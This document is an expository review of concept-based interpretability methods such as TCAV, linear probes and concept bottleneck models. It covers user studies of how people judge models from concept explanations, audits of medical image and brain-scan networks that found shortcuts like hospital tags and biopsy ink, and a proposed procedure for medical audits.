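Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, think the words we use are part of the problem. (Geirhos led the study with the elephant-skinned cat, and Kim led the work on TCAV.) Their premise is that people and machines divide the world into different concepts. A network may have something close to our idea of stripes, but the two probably differ in ways nobody has examined, and using the familiar word encourages people to assume they are the same.

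Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing new words. The "striped" vector that raised the logit for leopards could be labeled "stripes-M", with M for machine, to remind users that they still have to find out what the label covers. Hewitt and colleagues also cite work in which researchers extracted unfamiliar strategies from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. This suggests that people can learn a machine's concept even when they have no word for it.

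Hewitt and colleagues accept that ordinary language may be able to describe anything if the description is long enough, but they argue that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine, whereas a short word like "house" also gives us "houseboat". This is a good argument for convenient shorthand, but it doesn't establish the stronger claim in their title, because a clumsy description of what a network responds to can still be correct.

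Their experiments use language models, where a user can put a new word in a prompt and see whether the answer changes as intended. In one, they trained a word to stand for what a model rates as a good response. The model gave its answers an average rating of 3.8 out of 5 when asked for "extremely good" ones in this sense, and 3.2 when asked for the opposite. An ordinary image classifier takes no prompts, so a word for one of its concepts would need a different test, such as whether people who have learned the word from examples can predict the classifier's answers.

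The main reason to keep human concepts is that people want to know about them. An auditor who asks about gender, for example, needs the human concept of gender to measure how far the network's concept differs from it.

Searching directly for a known concept also works better than relying on an unsupervised method to discover it. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, trained linear probes and sparse autoencoders on two language models, using sentences with four known properties, such as tense and sentiment. The probes identified the properties much more accurately than the autoencoders did until the correlation between two properties exceeded about 0.9. Mueller and colleagues recommend supervised methods, such as linear probes, when the concepts are known in advance.

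Most of the autoencoder features responded to only one property, but it generally took about ten features to capture a property fully. Changing a single feature often affected several properties. These results come from text, but if image classifiers behave the same way, a new word for one feature could name only part of a concept.

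## Studies of people who judge models by concept explanations

A correct concept score is useful only if the person reading it draws the right conclusion about the network. The original TCAV experiments did not test this, because the 50 participants, who were right only 52% of the time, saw saliency maps, not concept scores. Later studies showed people concept explanations, and the results depended a good deal on whether participants knew what to look for.

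### A hospital tag that nobody has mentioned

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays without being told that it relies on a hospital tag in the images.

To test whether explanations would help her, they trained networks with this kind of fault. They used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they altered the training pictures of one class by adding a tag or vertical stripes, or by blurring the background.

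They then checked whether each network had learned the shortcut. They added the signal to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes, and measured the share it now assigned to the class that had carried the signal in training. They classed a network as faulty if this share was above 85%, and as normal if it was below 10% for every class and all three signals. This check is stronger than the accuracy comparison in the caption experiment because it changes the image itself.

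For the hand X-rays, a radiologist marked the regions that doctors inspect to judge a child's age: three groups of finger joints, two forearm bones and the wrist. Adebayo and colleagues ran TCAV with these six concepts and the planted signals, fitting 100 linear classifiers to guard against chance results.

When the researchers tested for the tag or the stripes directly, the scores showed that the faulty network relied on them. TCAV missed the blur even when they tested for it, although adding blur did change the faulty network's labels. With only the six medical concepts, they found no significant difference between faulty and normal networks for any of the signals. The test could have missed a small difference with so few concepts, but there is also a simple reason to expect none.

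Suppose the logit for the youngest group is 2j in a normal network and 0.1j + 5t in a faulty one, where j stands for the finger joints and t for the tag. With a clean vector for the joints, S is 2 in the normal network and 0.1 in the faulty one. Both values are positive for every image, so "finger joints" scores 1.0 in both networks. The faulty network hardly uses the joints, but this doesn't affect the score, which depends only on the sign of S. An engineer who looked at the size of S would still need a normal network for comparison, and she has only the one she was given.

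Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step of ACE, the method that cuts photographs into pieces and groups them. The step isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples, so automatic discovery might not have put the tag on her list. It was also ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

### What 200 people recommended

In the second part of the study, Adebayo and colleagues showed 200 people explanations of a dog-breed classifier. About a quarter were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and another quarter were unfamiliar with machine learning. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that the model might rely on spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

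| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who were warned about possible signals and saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty model, giving it a median rating of 2. People who got the warning but no explanation gave it a median of 4. People who saw TCAV scores without the warning gave it a median of 3, the middle of the scale, which Adebayo and colleagues do not count as a rejection.

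The ratings of the normal model complicate this conclusion. With TCAV, the faulty model's median rating was one point below the normal model's both without the warning (3 against 4) and with it (2 against 3). The warning may therefore have made people harsher towards both models instead of better at telling them apart. Its drawback was that the normal model also lost a point. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle the matter, but the difference between 3 and 2 is important for an auditor who must approve or reject a single model.

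### Why TCAV raised few false alarms

Adebayo and colleagues also report that TCAV rarely flagged a planted signal in a normal network, while saliency maps often did. Their evidence for this is less clear, because their table records no significant difference between normal and faulty networks in the false-alarm comparison, which by their definition would suggest more false alarms. In the text, they interpret the result the opposite way and cite a comparison of average scores in support.

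Even if the claim is right, it doesn't conflict with the experiments in which colour scored 1.0 for a network that didn't use it. Colour was linked to the class in that network's training pictures, and probably in its concept pictures, whereas the normal networks here had no planted signal to learn.

A clean network can still produce false alarms, as the microscope lens in the skin images showed. Whether it does here depends on which X-rays carried the tag when Adebayo and colleagues built the tag vector. They say only that these images all have tags. A program can add a tag to an X-ray of a hand of any age, and if they added the tags that way, the vector should not have responded to age.

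An engineer in a hospital would probably have to collect X-rays that already have tags. If most of those X-rays show young children, the tag could score high for the youngest group even in a sound network.

The dog concepts had a problem of this kind. Crowd workers looked at one picture of each breed and answered questions such as whether it had floppy ears, and the researchers applied the answers to every picture of that breed. The pictures for "floppy ears" were therefore all the pictures of certain breeds, so the vector could respond to anything those breeds share. Nobody knows how much the network used the ears, so the results would not have revealed a false positive for them.

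### A reply with a classifier as the judge

Later in 2022, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues argued in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations contain more evidence of unknown signals than the earlier study had found. They objected that the earlier study's measures use different units for different kinds of explanation and are hard to interpret. In their own trial, one of these measures scored heatmaps of pure noise at 0.965 and ideal heatmaps at 1.000.

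The Explainer Divergence Score replaces the human judge with a trained classifier. For each planted signal (a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole picture), the study used 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't, all trained on computer-drawn shapes. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind, then judged from one explanation at a time whether each of the remaining 60 networks relied on the signal. The score is the classifier's accuracy, and guessing would give 50%.

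| Pictures | Signal | Heatmaps | Influential training pictures | Concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat shapes | Square | 80% | 89% | 72% |
| Flat shapes | Stripe | 83% | 88% | 71% |
| Flat shapes | Noise | 72% | 80% | 74% |
| 3D shapes | Square | 100% | 68% | 60% |
| 3D shapes | Stripe | 100% | 87% | 72% |
| 3D shapes | Noise | 99% | 70% | 57% |

The judge did better than guessing with concepts in every case, but concepts were usually the least informative of the three. The judge's accuracy with concepts was only 56% to 65% on pictures from an unaffected class with no signal in them, which are the closest match to the engineer's situation.

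This is a good answer to the claim that explanations contain no trace of an unknown signal, but it doesn't help the engineer much. The judge had learned from 70 networks with the fault it was looking for, and anyone who could supply those networks would already know about the fault. A stronger test would train the judge on networks that rely on squares and try it on networks that rely on stripes, but Cardozo and colleagues don't report one.

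The concept method also differed from TCAV. It predicts from a network's activations which concepts an image contains, and the discussion suggests that the planted signal was one of those concepts. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that people often cannot perceive the information the judge used, so their result is compatible with that of the study of 200 people.

### Finding an unlisted feature by eye

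Someone may notice a feature in the pictures even if it isn't on the list. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 240 people and computer-drawn animals made of blocks. Leg position defined the two classes, but colour and block shape also tended to differ between them. The researchers changed one attribute at a time to measure how much the network relied on it. Changing the legs flipped the label in 41.7% of images, colour in 7.1%, block shape in 3.9% and background in 2.6%.

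Participants had to say which attributes mattered to the network. Some saw concepts that a program had extracted from it, each illustrated by five pictures with highlighted regions. Others saw only a grid of 50 pictures sorted by the network's output, and they did better. The concepts had no names, and each correlated only weakly with the output (0.21 to 0.34), so we can't infer much from the study about testing a named concept such as "blue". It does support a very quick precaution, which is to sort photographs by their zebra logit and look for grass before choosing any concepts.

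Noticing a repeated background doesn't help people who see nothing wrong with it. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 people images of trespassers near railway tracks, along with a simulated classifier's verdict on whether each situation was dangerous. Five more images illustrated what the classifier had supposedly used. If all five had the same background as the original, the background was part of the classifier's concept of danger.

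An instruction video had warned participants that concept images can be too similar and that the classifier may then fail elsewhere. They still rated its performance at 55.0 out of 100 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, not a significant difference. Only 5 of the 59 participants rated it at least five points higher with varied backgrounds, while 14 rated it higher with identical ones. By contrast, the average rating fell from 60.1 to 48.5 when the person's distance from the tracks varied.

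Müller and Klausing suspect that participants rated how relevant each feature was to danger instead of considering what the classifier had learned. The researchers partly encouraged this by asking how well the classifier had done its job, not whether it relied on the background. *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025) reports a related confusion in an earlier experiment with 33 people. Participants gave similar ratings to concept images showing various actions on the tracks and to images that all showed the same wrong action, even though the first set could indicate a classifier that generalises well and the second indicates one that has misread the scene.

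A list of named concepts makes an unwanted background easier to spot, but only if the background is on the list. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), study participants marked irrelevant concepts for removal. The researchers had added potentially spurious concepts to the concept bank themselves, so for this model the task tests whether people recognise a bad concept, not whether they would think of it.

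### How many concepts people can use

People cope poorly with long lists of concepts, which limits the obvious remedy of testing far more. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured this with 125 people from a crowdsourcing site. Each participant saw ten photographs. Some ticked which of 8, 16 or 32 listed concepts were present in each photograph, while others saw ten example pictures for each class instead. Each tick counted towards weighted sums for four kinds of scene, and the scene with the highest total was the predicted output of the network. The researchers used only photographs for which correct ticks would give the right answer.

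| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Correct predictions | Median time per photograph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example pictures | not applicable | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

With 32 concepts, people overlooked more than two fifths of those present. Their predictions barely changed with the length of the list, perhaps because a few concepts had most of the total weight. In a 37-concept explanation of "bedroom", for instance, the bed had a weight of 4.2 and a flower only 0.1, so overlooking the flower would hardly matter.

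Even the best group was only about five percentage points ahead of the people who saw example pictures. Individual results varied so widely (standard deviations of 24 and 30 points) that the gap is little evidence of an advantage. Ramaswamy and colleagues also showed participants how an explanation's accuracy rises with its length and asked which length they preferred. Only 6% chose 64 concepts, the longest option, and 82% chose 8, 16 or 32.

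This conflicts with the need to cover a network's behaviour, since even with 112 attributes, ELUDE reproduced less than half of a network's answers for 16 kinds of scene. A list short enough for people to use can therefore leave out most of what the network does, and people may not properly read one long enough to cover it.

The conflict is milder for TCAV than for a weighted sum, because the analyst doesn't have to mark which concepts appear in photographs, and a computer can score 500 concepts as easily as 8. She could test a long list and show her readers a short one, along with the share of the network's behaviour that the short list leaves unexplained. But if she shows only the concepts that experts expect, she may leave out the hospital tag even after finding it.

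### Six concepts and a second opinion

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, used only six concepts because of this limit. In two experiments with 705 people in total, participants classified emails as fraudulent or legitimate, or sorted photographs of sparrows into two species. The sparrow concepts included "striped chest" and "white throat". Each participant judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them.

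| Help from the model | Emails correct | Sparrows correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its label | 81% | 79% |
| Its label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The same, with concepts the user can change | 83% | 83% |

For sparrows, people were significantly more accurate when they saw the label with concepts than with no help. The label alone did not improve accuracy significantly, but the difference between the label alone and the label with concepts was not significant in either experiment. The significant gains on sparrows came from photographs the model had classified correctly, where accuracy rose from 74% without help to 90% with concepts. The concepts seem to have helped people accept correct labels more than they helped them reject wrong ones.

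People did notice mistakes in the concepts. They changed 33% of the sparrow concepts that the model had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did so. Excluding them raised accuracy on sparrows to 86%, which was only just significantly better than with the label alone (p = 0.049). The exclusion means this comparison is no longer fully randomised, and people who try the controls may also be more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference for emails.

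A smaller study, *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), found less benefit. It gave concept models to 12 people with expertise in dermatology, who diagnosed skin conditions, and to 104 lay people, who played blackjack. Concepts made people agree with the model more often but did not significantly improve accuracy, and people's trust was sometimes misplaced.

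Both studies measured whether people did a task better, not whether they understood what the model relies on. They also used concept bottleneck models, so their results may not apply to TCAV scores for an ordinary network. Using six concepts was feasible in the bird task partly because there were only two species to tell apart, and Bogani and colleagues expect tasks with more classes to need longer lists.

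### Preferred explanations and accurate ones

Some evaluations ask people which explanation they prefer. For *CBX-Bench*, Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026) collected 2,700 such judgements, mostly from students. Three people compared each of 900 pairs of explanations from concept bottleneck models, and all three agreed on only 31.4% of the pairs. The researchers then selected a panel of five vision-language models that reproduced 70.7% of the clear human preferences, compared with 50% expected from random rankings. They use this panel to rank new concept models.

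The annotators saw the photograph, the correct class and each model's prediction, and chose the explanation that better supported the image and the prediction. This criterion favors lists that sound sensible. If a network judges age by a hospital tag, the accurate explanation is "hospital tag", but an annotator could reasonably prefer a list of finger joints.

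## Concept tests of medical image models

Doctors diagnose many diseases from written checklists, which give an analyst defensible concepts to test in a medical network. But a checklist describes how a doctor should judge an image, and the network may have learned to use something else, such as a hospital tag on a hand X-ray, which no guideline for reading those X-rays mentions. In published audits, researchers found such shortcuts mainly when they looked beyond the guidelines.

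### Grading damage to the retina

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Doctors grade it from photographs of the back of the eye, from level 0 (no damage) to level 4. Each level has typical signs. Level 1 should show only microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels. New abnormal vessels appear only at level 4.

Kim and colleagues used these signs as concepts to test a network that predicts the level, and discussed the results with a doctor. For level 4, the relevant signs scored high and an irrelevant one scored low. For level 1, microaneurysms scored high, but so did a sign abbreviated as HMA, which is more typical of level 2. The network also often graded level 1 eyes as level 2, which Kim and colleagues considered consistent with the high HMA score. The doctor said she would like to tell the network to give HMA less weight at level 1.

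That advice could make the over-grading worse. A high score for level 1 means that more HMA raises the level 1 logit, which by itself makes the answer "level 1" more likely. Over-grading depends on whether HMA raises the level 2 logit by more. Suppose m and h measure microaneurysms and HMA, and the logits are

level 1: m + 0.5h

level 2: m + 2h − 1.

HMA scores 1.0 for both levels, and the network predicts level 2 once h exceeds 0.67. If an engineer removes HMA from the level 1 logit, the network predicts level 2 once h exceeds 0.5. To explain the over-grading, an analyst would have to take the slope of the difference between the two logits.

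Correlation between the signs could also explain the score. If the network used only microaneurysms to recognise level 1, HMA would still score high as long as its pictures showed more microaneurysms than the counterexamples did. Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, use a collection of 1,842 retinal photographs, of which 1,424 show microaneurysms and 1,456 show haemorrhages. At least 71% of the photographs with haemorrhages therefore also show microaneurysms. Eye doctors also commonly use HMA to mean haemorrhages and microaneurysms together, and if the concept was defined that way, it includes microaneurysms. Kim and colleagues used pictures of the other signs as counterexamples, which should reduce the problem, but they don't report how many of those pictures showed microaneurysms.

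Storås and Sundgaard ran a similar test with six signs from the grading criteria. For each sign, they used 45 examples and 45 counterexamples, and balanced the other five signs between the two sets. Microaneurysms then ranked first for level 1, which matches the grading guideline. Because the network and the photographs both differed from those in the earlier test, this doesn't establish what caused the earlier result.

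At level 2, however, the top-ranked sign was a vessel abnormality called IRMA, which is mainly a sign of level 3. The balancing makes overlap with the other five signs a less likely explanation. When Storås and Sundgaard inspected the photographs, they found IRMA in several level 2 eyes. The network also graded several level 3 eyes as level 2, as one would expect if IRMA raises the level 2 logit. The network had probably learned the grades as people assigned them, which differed slightly from the guideline's definitions.

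Testing a different list of concepts could have raised different suspicions. Kim and colleagues included laser scars, which are traces of treatment, so a network that relies on them recognises patients whom a doctor has already diagnosed. The six signs include neither laser scars nor the source of the photograph. Storås and Sundgaard trained on four collections, and level 0 makes up 73% of the largest but only 5% of the one with 1,842 photographs. A network that could recognise the collection would have a strong clue to the grade, and an analyst could have tested the concept "comes from this collection" without labelling any images.

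### Clinical signs and artefacts in skin images

Skin images contain many artefacts. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision*, cite an earlier finding that a network could separate melanoma from benign lesions with an AUC of 73% even when the lesion was completely covered. (The AUC is the chance that a random melanoma gets a higher score than a random benign lesion, so guessing gives 50%.)

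Yan and colleagues drew their concepts from two sources. Dermatologists had labelled 12 clinical concepts, such as regular and irregular streaks, in an existing collection. To find artefacts, the team used a program to group images by where the network had focused. People then inspected and named the groups, finding dark corners, rulers, dense hair and air pockets. Dark corners were much more common in melanoma images than in benign ones.

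Nicolson and colleagues re-examined this approach on a similar network and added TCAV, which Yan and colleagues had not used. They kept the 12 clinical concepts and labelled rulers, dark corners and dark borders by hand as possible artefacts. As mentioned earlier, the boundaries for the clinical concepts were poor. They were at most 75% accurate, even when the counterexamples were images that dermatologists had marked "absent" for that sign. The boundaries for the artefacts were 80 to 90% accurate, probably because a dark corner is much easier to detect than an irregular streak.

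The TCAV scores did not show this difference. Scores for plausible clinical concepts were much the same with random counterexamples, and many agreed across layers, while scores for artefacts were often not significant. An analyst looking only at the scores would have concluded that the network judges moles roughly as a dermatologist does.

#### Why opposite signs can look alike

With "absent" images as counterexamples, "regular vascular structures" had a similarity of 0.11 with its opposite and zero or less with every other concept. With random counterexamples, opposite concepts no longer stood out as the most similar pairs.

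The difference-of-means formula from Schnoor and colleagues shows how this can happen. Suppose one feature records whether a lesion has streaks and another records how irregular they are, with average activations of (0, 0) for no streaks, (1, −1) for regular streaks and (1, 1) for irregular ones.

| Concept | Counterexamples | Vector before scaling | What the vector represents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
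| Irregular streaks | No streaks | (1, 1) | Streaks and irregularity |
| Regular streaks | No streaks | (1, −1) | Streaks and regularity |
| Irregular streaks | Regular streaks | (0, 2) | Irregularity alone |

If the network raises the melanoma logit for streaks of any kind, the first two vectors both score 1.0. Only the third can show whether irregularity matters.

Nicolson and colleagues expected the vectors for opposite signs to have a negative similarity. When they did not, they concluded that the vectors did not represent their concepts. I find this evidence less convincing than the low accuracy, because two vectors that share their counterexamples normally have some similarity. If the averages for regular, irregular and absent were all equally far apart, the difference-of-means vectors would have a similarity of 0.5, so 0.11 is rather low.

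#### The ruler

The artefact vectors were better but still inconclusive. The vector for dark borders had most of its weight at the top of the image, so Nicolson and colleagues flipped the concept pictures at random to remove positional bias. Accuracy then rose for all three artefacts, and more of the scores became significant. The new scores gave weak evidence that the network used dark corners. The ruler counted towards melanoma at one layer and against it at another, though the accuracy of the two vectors differed by less than one percentage point. Painting the rulers out of some images would test more directly whether they affect the network's predictions.

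### Classifiers trained to use one known sign

*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* checks audits on classifiers for which the right answer is known. The concepts are the seven signs of a standard dermatology checklist. The researchers trained control classifiers to detect one sign each, then tested whether an audit would pick out that sign.

Their first attempt shows how easily a concept can be given the wrong pictures. They trained a control classifier for "blue-whitish veil" to separate the quarter of images with the highest estimated values for that sign from the quarter with the lowest. But hardly any images show a clear veil (only 41 of 33,126 had an estimated value of 0.5 or more). The two groups differed by just 0.33 standard deviations in veil and by 1.22 in vascular structures, so the classifier had mostly learned about blood vessels.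 TCAV still ranked veil as the classifier's most important concept, because the concept pictures were chosen using the same estimates and had the same bias.

The researchers then paired images that differed in one sign but matched closely on the other six, and trained four controls for each of four signs. TCAV identified the right sign in 11 of the 16 controls but failed on all four vision transformers, a newer type of network. Another audit, which used an image generator to strengthen or weaken each sign, was right in all 16. A plain regression of the classifier's output on estimates of the signs was also right in all 16, but matching had removed most of the correlations that would usually distort its results.

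The image generator doesn't isolate concepts cleanly either. Its "pigmentation" setting raised a separate evaluator's estimate of pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations and its estimate of veil by 7.2. The main finding is that this setting raised the melanoma logit in all 21 classifiers from two datasets, but the classifiers may have been responding partly to the veil.

The researchers also tested 18 classifiers trained on shuffled labels, which could not have learned anything about melanoma. These classifiers also responded to the generator's settings by a statistically significant amount, so significance alone did not show that a classifier had learned a sign of melanoma. When the researchers put the outputs on a common scale, the real classifiers responded about four times as strongly to pigmentation as the ones trained on shuffled labels.

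All seven concepts are clinical signs. The paper cites an earlier finding that when surgeons had marked lesions with ink, the share of benign lesions that a certified network correctly identified as benign fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. Ink was not one of the seven concepts, so the audit could not have found this fault in any of the 21 classifiers.

### Twenty thousand words as candidates

In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenFlamingo, an open family of models from 2023 that answer questions about images. They started with the 20,000 most common English words and added dermatology terms. A model like CLIP rated how well each word fitted each skin image, and a linear fit from the network's activations to those ratings gave a vector for the word. They then averaged S over the images, which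 keeps information about its size that is lost in a TCAV score.

The vectors for "tattoo" and "purpura" (purple spots from bleeding under the skin) both made the answer "malignant" more likely. But the images that best matched these vectors showed the blue and purple ink that dermatologists use to mark a lesion for biopsy, not tattoos or purpura. The effect appeared for dark skin in every setting, but for light skin only when the prompt contained no worked examples.

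To check this, Janizek and colleagues drew purple dots on AI-generated pictures of skin. The dots had an effect in exactly the settings expected from the vectors. This is strong evidence because the dots were the only change.

In a skin-lesion classifier, a vector called "hair" represented scalps and made the label "malignant" less likely. Lesions on generated pictures of scalps also got lower probabilities of malignancy than lesions on plain skin, but the whole background differed between these pictures, not just the body part. In chest X-rays, a vector called "wiring" responded to pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, which are signs that a doctor was already worried about the patient.

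A dermatologist's checklist would have contained none of these concepts. The word list didn't contain the exact term "biopsy ink" either, but it was long enough to include something close, and the researchers looked at the pictures instead of relying on the name. The edited images are much better evidence than the significance test, which is weaker than it looks. The researchers apply a t-test to scores from repeated resamples of the same images, so an analyst can make almost any p-value smaller by resampling more often.

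Another way to find artefacts is to search the network's own units. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) compares the neurons of a melanoma classifier with the ABCDE rule that dermatologists use (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving). Some neurons matched valid signs, such as a blue-white veil. Other neurons that were highly relevant to the predictions responded to a scale bar, a blue plaster or red skin. Plasters and red skin counted towards "other", and the scale bar counted slightly towards melanoma.

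### Drinking and age in brain scans

Rane and colleagues applied ICON, their method for dividing a layer's variance, to brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They chose 30 concepts, including sex, income, blood pressure, cognitive tests and scanner settings, and compared ICON with linear probes.

#### A classifier of binge drinkers

The first network separated people who binge drink at least weekly from people who never do, with 60.0% accuracy. ICON attributed the network's final output mainly to sex and almost none of it to drinking. The probes also ranked sex highly, but they gave importance to drinking, body mass index and a history of addiction too. The network might therefore have detected some trace of drinking in the brain.

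Rane and colleagues trained a second network on a sample in which sex and binge drinking were unrelated. Its accuracy was 53.3%, so most of the first network's advantage over guessing had depended on sex. Simple arithmetic points the same way. In the first sample, sex and drinking had a correlation of 0.23. If both are split about evenly, someone who guesses from sex alone will be right

(1 + 0.23) / 2 = 61.5%

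of the time. The network, with a whole brain scan to work from, did slightly worse.

Retraining produces a new network, so this check shows that there was little else to learn from the scans, but it is only indirect evidence of what the first network used. Testing the first network separately on men and women would be more direct. An accuracy of 53.3% on about 1,200 people is also a little over two standard errors above chance, so the scans may still contain a weak sign of drinking or another shortcut.

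If sex had not been on the list of concepts, ICON would have assigned part of sex's share to concepts that correlate with it, including drinking. The analysis could then have seemed to show that the network had detected a real effect of alcohol.

#### A predictor of age

The second network predicts a person's age from a brain scan, with an average error of 2.9 years. Researchers hope that a brain that looks older than the person's actual age is a sign of disease, so it matters whether scanner settings or social factors affect the prediction. ICON attributed 77% of the prediction's variance to age and less than 1% to a few other concepts combined, leaving about 22% unexplained. The probes gave high scores to several other concepts, especially employment status.

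Rane and colleagues used two further tests to decide between the methods. In the first, they selected a group of people in whom a concept was unrelated to age, and compared the network's error on this group with its error on a matched control group. In the second, they tested whether the prediction still varied with a concept after accounting for age and the other selected concepts. The table shows seven of the eight concepts they tested.

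| Concept | ICON share | Probe score | Change in error (years) | p-value in second test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date of scan | 0.4% | 0.001 | Not testable | below 0.001 |
| Reaction time | 0.1% | 0.082 | +0.010 | below 0.001 |
| Alcohol use | 0.1% | 0.007 | −0.031 | below 0.001 |
| Blood pressure | 0.1% | 0.072 | +0.038 | 0.0065 |
| Household income | 0.0% | 0.072 | +0.024 | 0.011 |
| Sex | 0.0% | 0.108 | −0.002 | 0.44 |
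| Employment status | 0.0% | 0.360 | Not testable | 0.15 |

None of the changes in error was significant. In the second test, the three significant concepts were the three that ICON had ranked highest after age. This agreement is not clear-cut, because reaction time was also in the probes' top five and blood pressure narrowly missed the corrected threshold of 0.00625. But there was no support for the probes' top two concepts, employment status and sex. Employment probably scored high because retired people are older, so a probe can use the predicted age to partly identify who has retired. The first test couldn't check this because the youngest age groups contained no retired people.

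The 77% for age is essentially the squared correlation between predicted and actual age, so it mostly reflects the network's accuracy. The remaining variance is the mismatch between the two ages, which researchers want to use as a sign of disease. The listed concepts explain hardly any of this mismatch. That is reassuring about scanner settings and income, but it doesn't show what causes the mismatch.

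### A procedure for medical audits

These cases suggest an order of work for an analyst who has a finished network and a guideline.

1. **List the suspected artefacts alongside the clinical signs.** She should add anything that could predict the label without showing the disease, such as the clinic, the device, ink, rulers, traces of treatment, and the patient's age and sex. A table of each candidate against the label, made before any test of the network, would have revealed the uneven retinal collections and the link between sex and drinking. Programs that group images by the network's focus can suggest more, but Delzer and Bender found that the usual one struggles with complex features and with very rare combinations of artefact and label.

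2. **Choose counterexamples that differ only in the concept.** To test irregular streaks, she can pair each image with one that has regular streaks and is otherwise as similar as possible, ideally from the same clinic and with the same diagnosis. She should then report how far the two piles still differ on every other listed concept. If there are too few pairs, she should leave the concept untested. The melanoma study required at least 50 pairs and left out one sign that had only 37.

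3. **Check the vectors before looking at the scores.** Each boundary should sort new images well, and the images that match a vector best should show what its name says. For opposite signs, she can fit one directly against the other and see whether the result agrees with the two separate vectors. She should do this first because a plausible score makes a bad vector easy to accept.

4. **Run the same audit on networks trained with shuffled labels.** This shows how large a response can arise when there is nothing to find. It needs access to training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

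5. **Confirm each important finding with a test that does not use the vector.** For ink or a ruler, she can edit the image. For sex or age, which nobody can edit cleanly, she can compare results within each group or retrain on balanced data. She should decide in advance which result would count against her conclusion, and apply the test to some low-scoring artefacts as well, since a correlated concept can hide a real effect.
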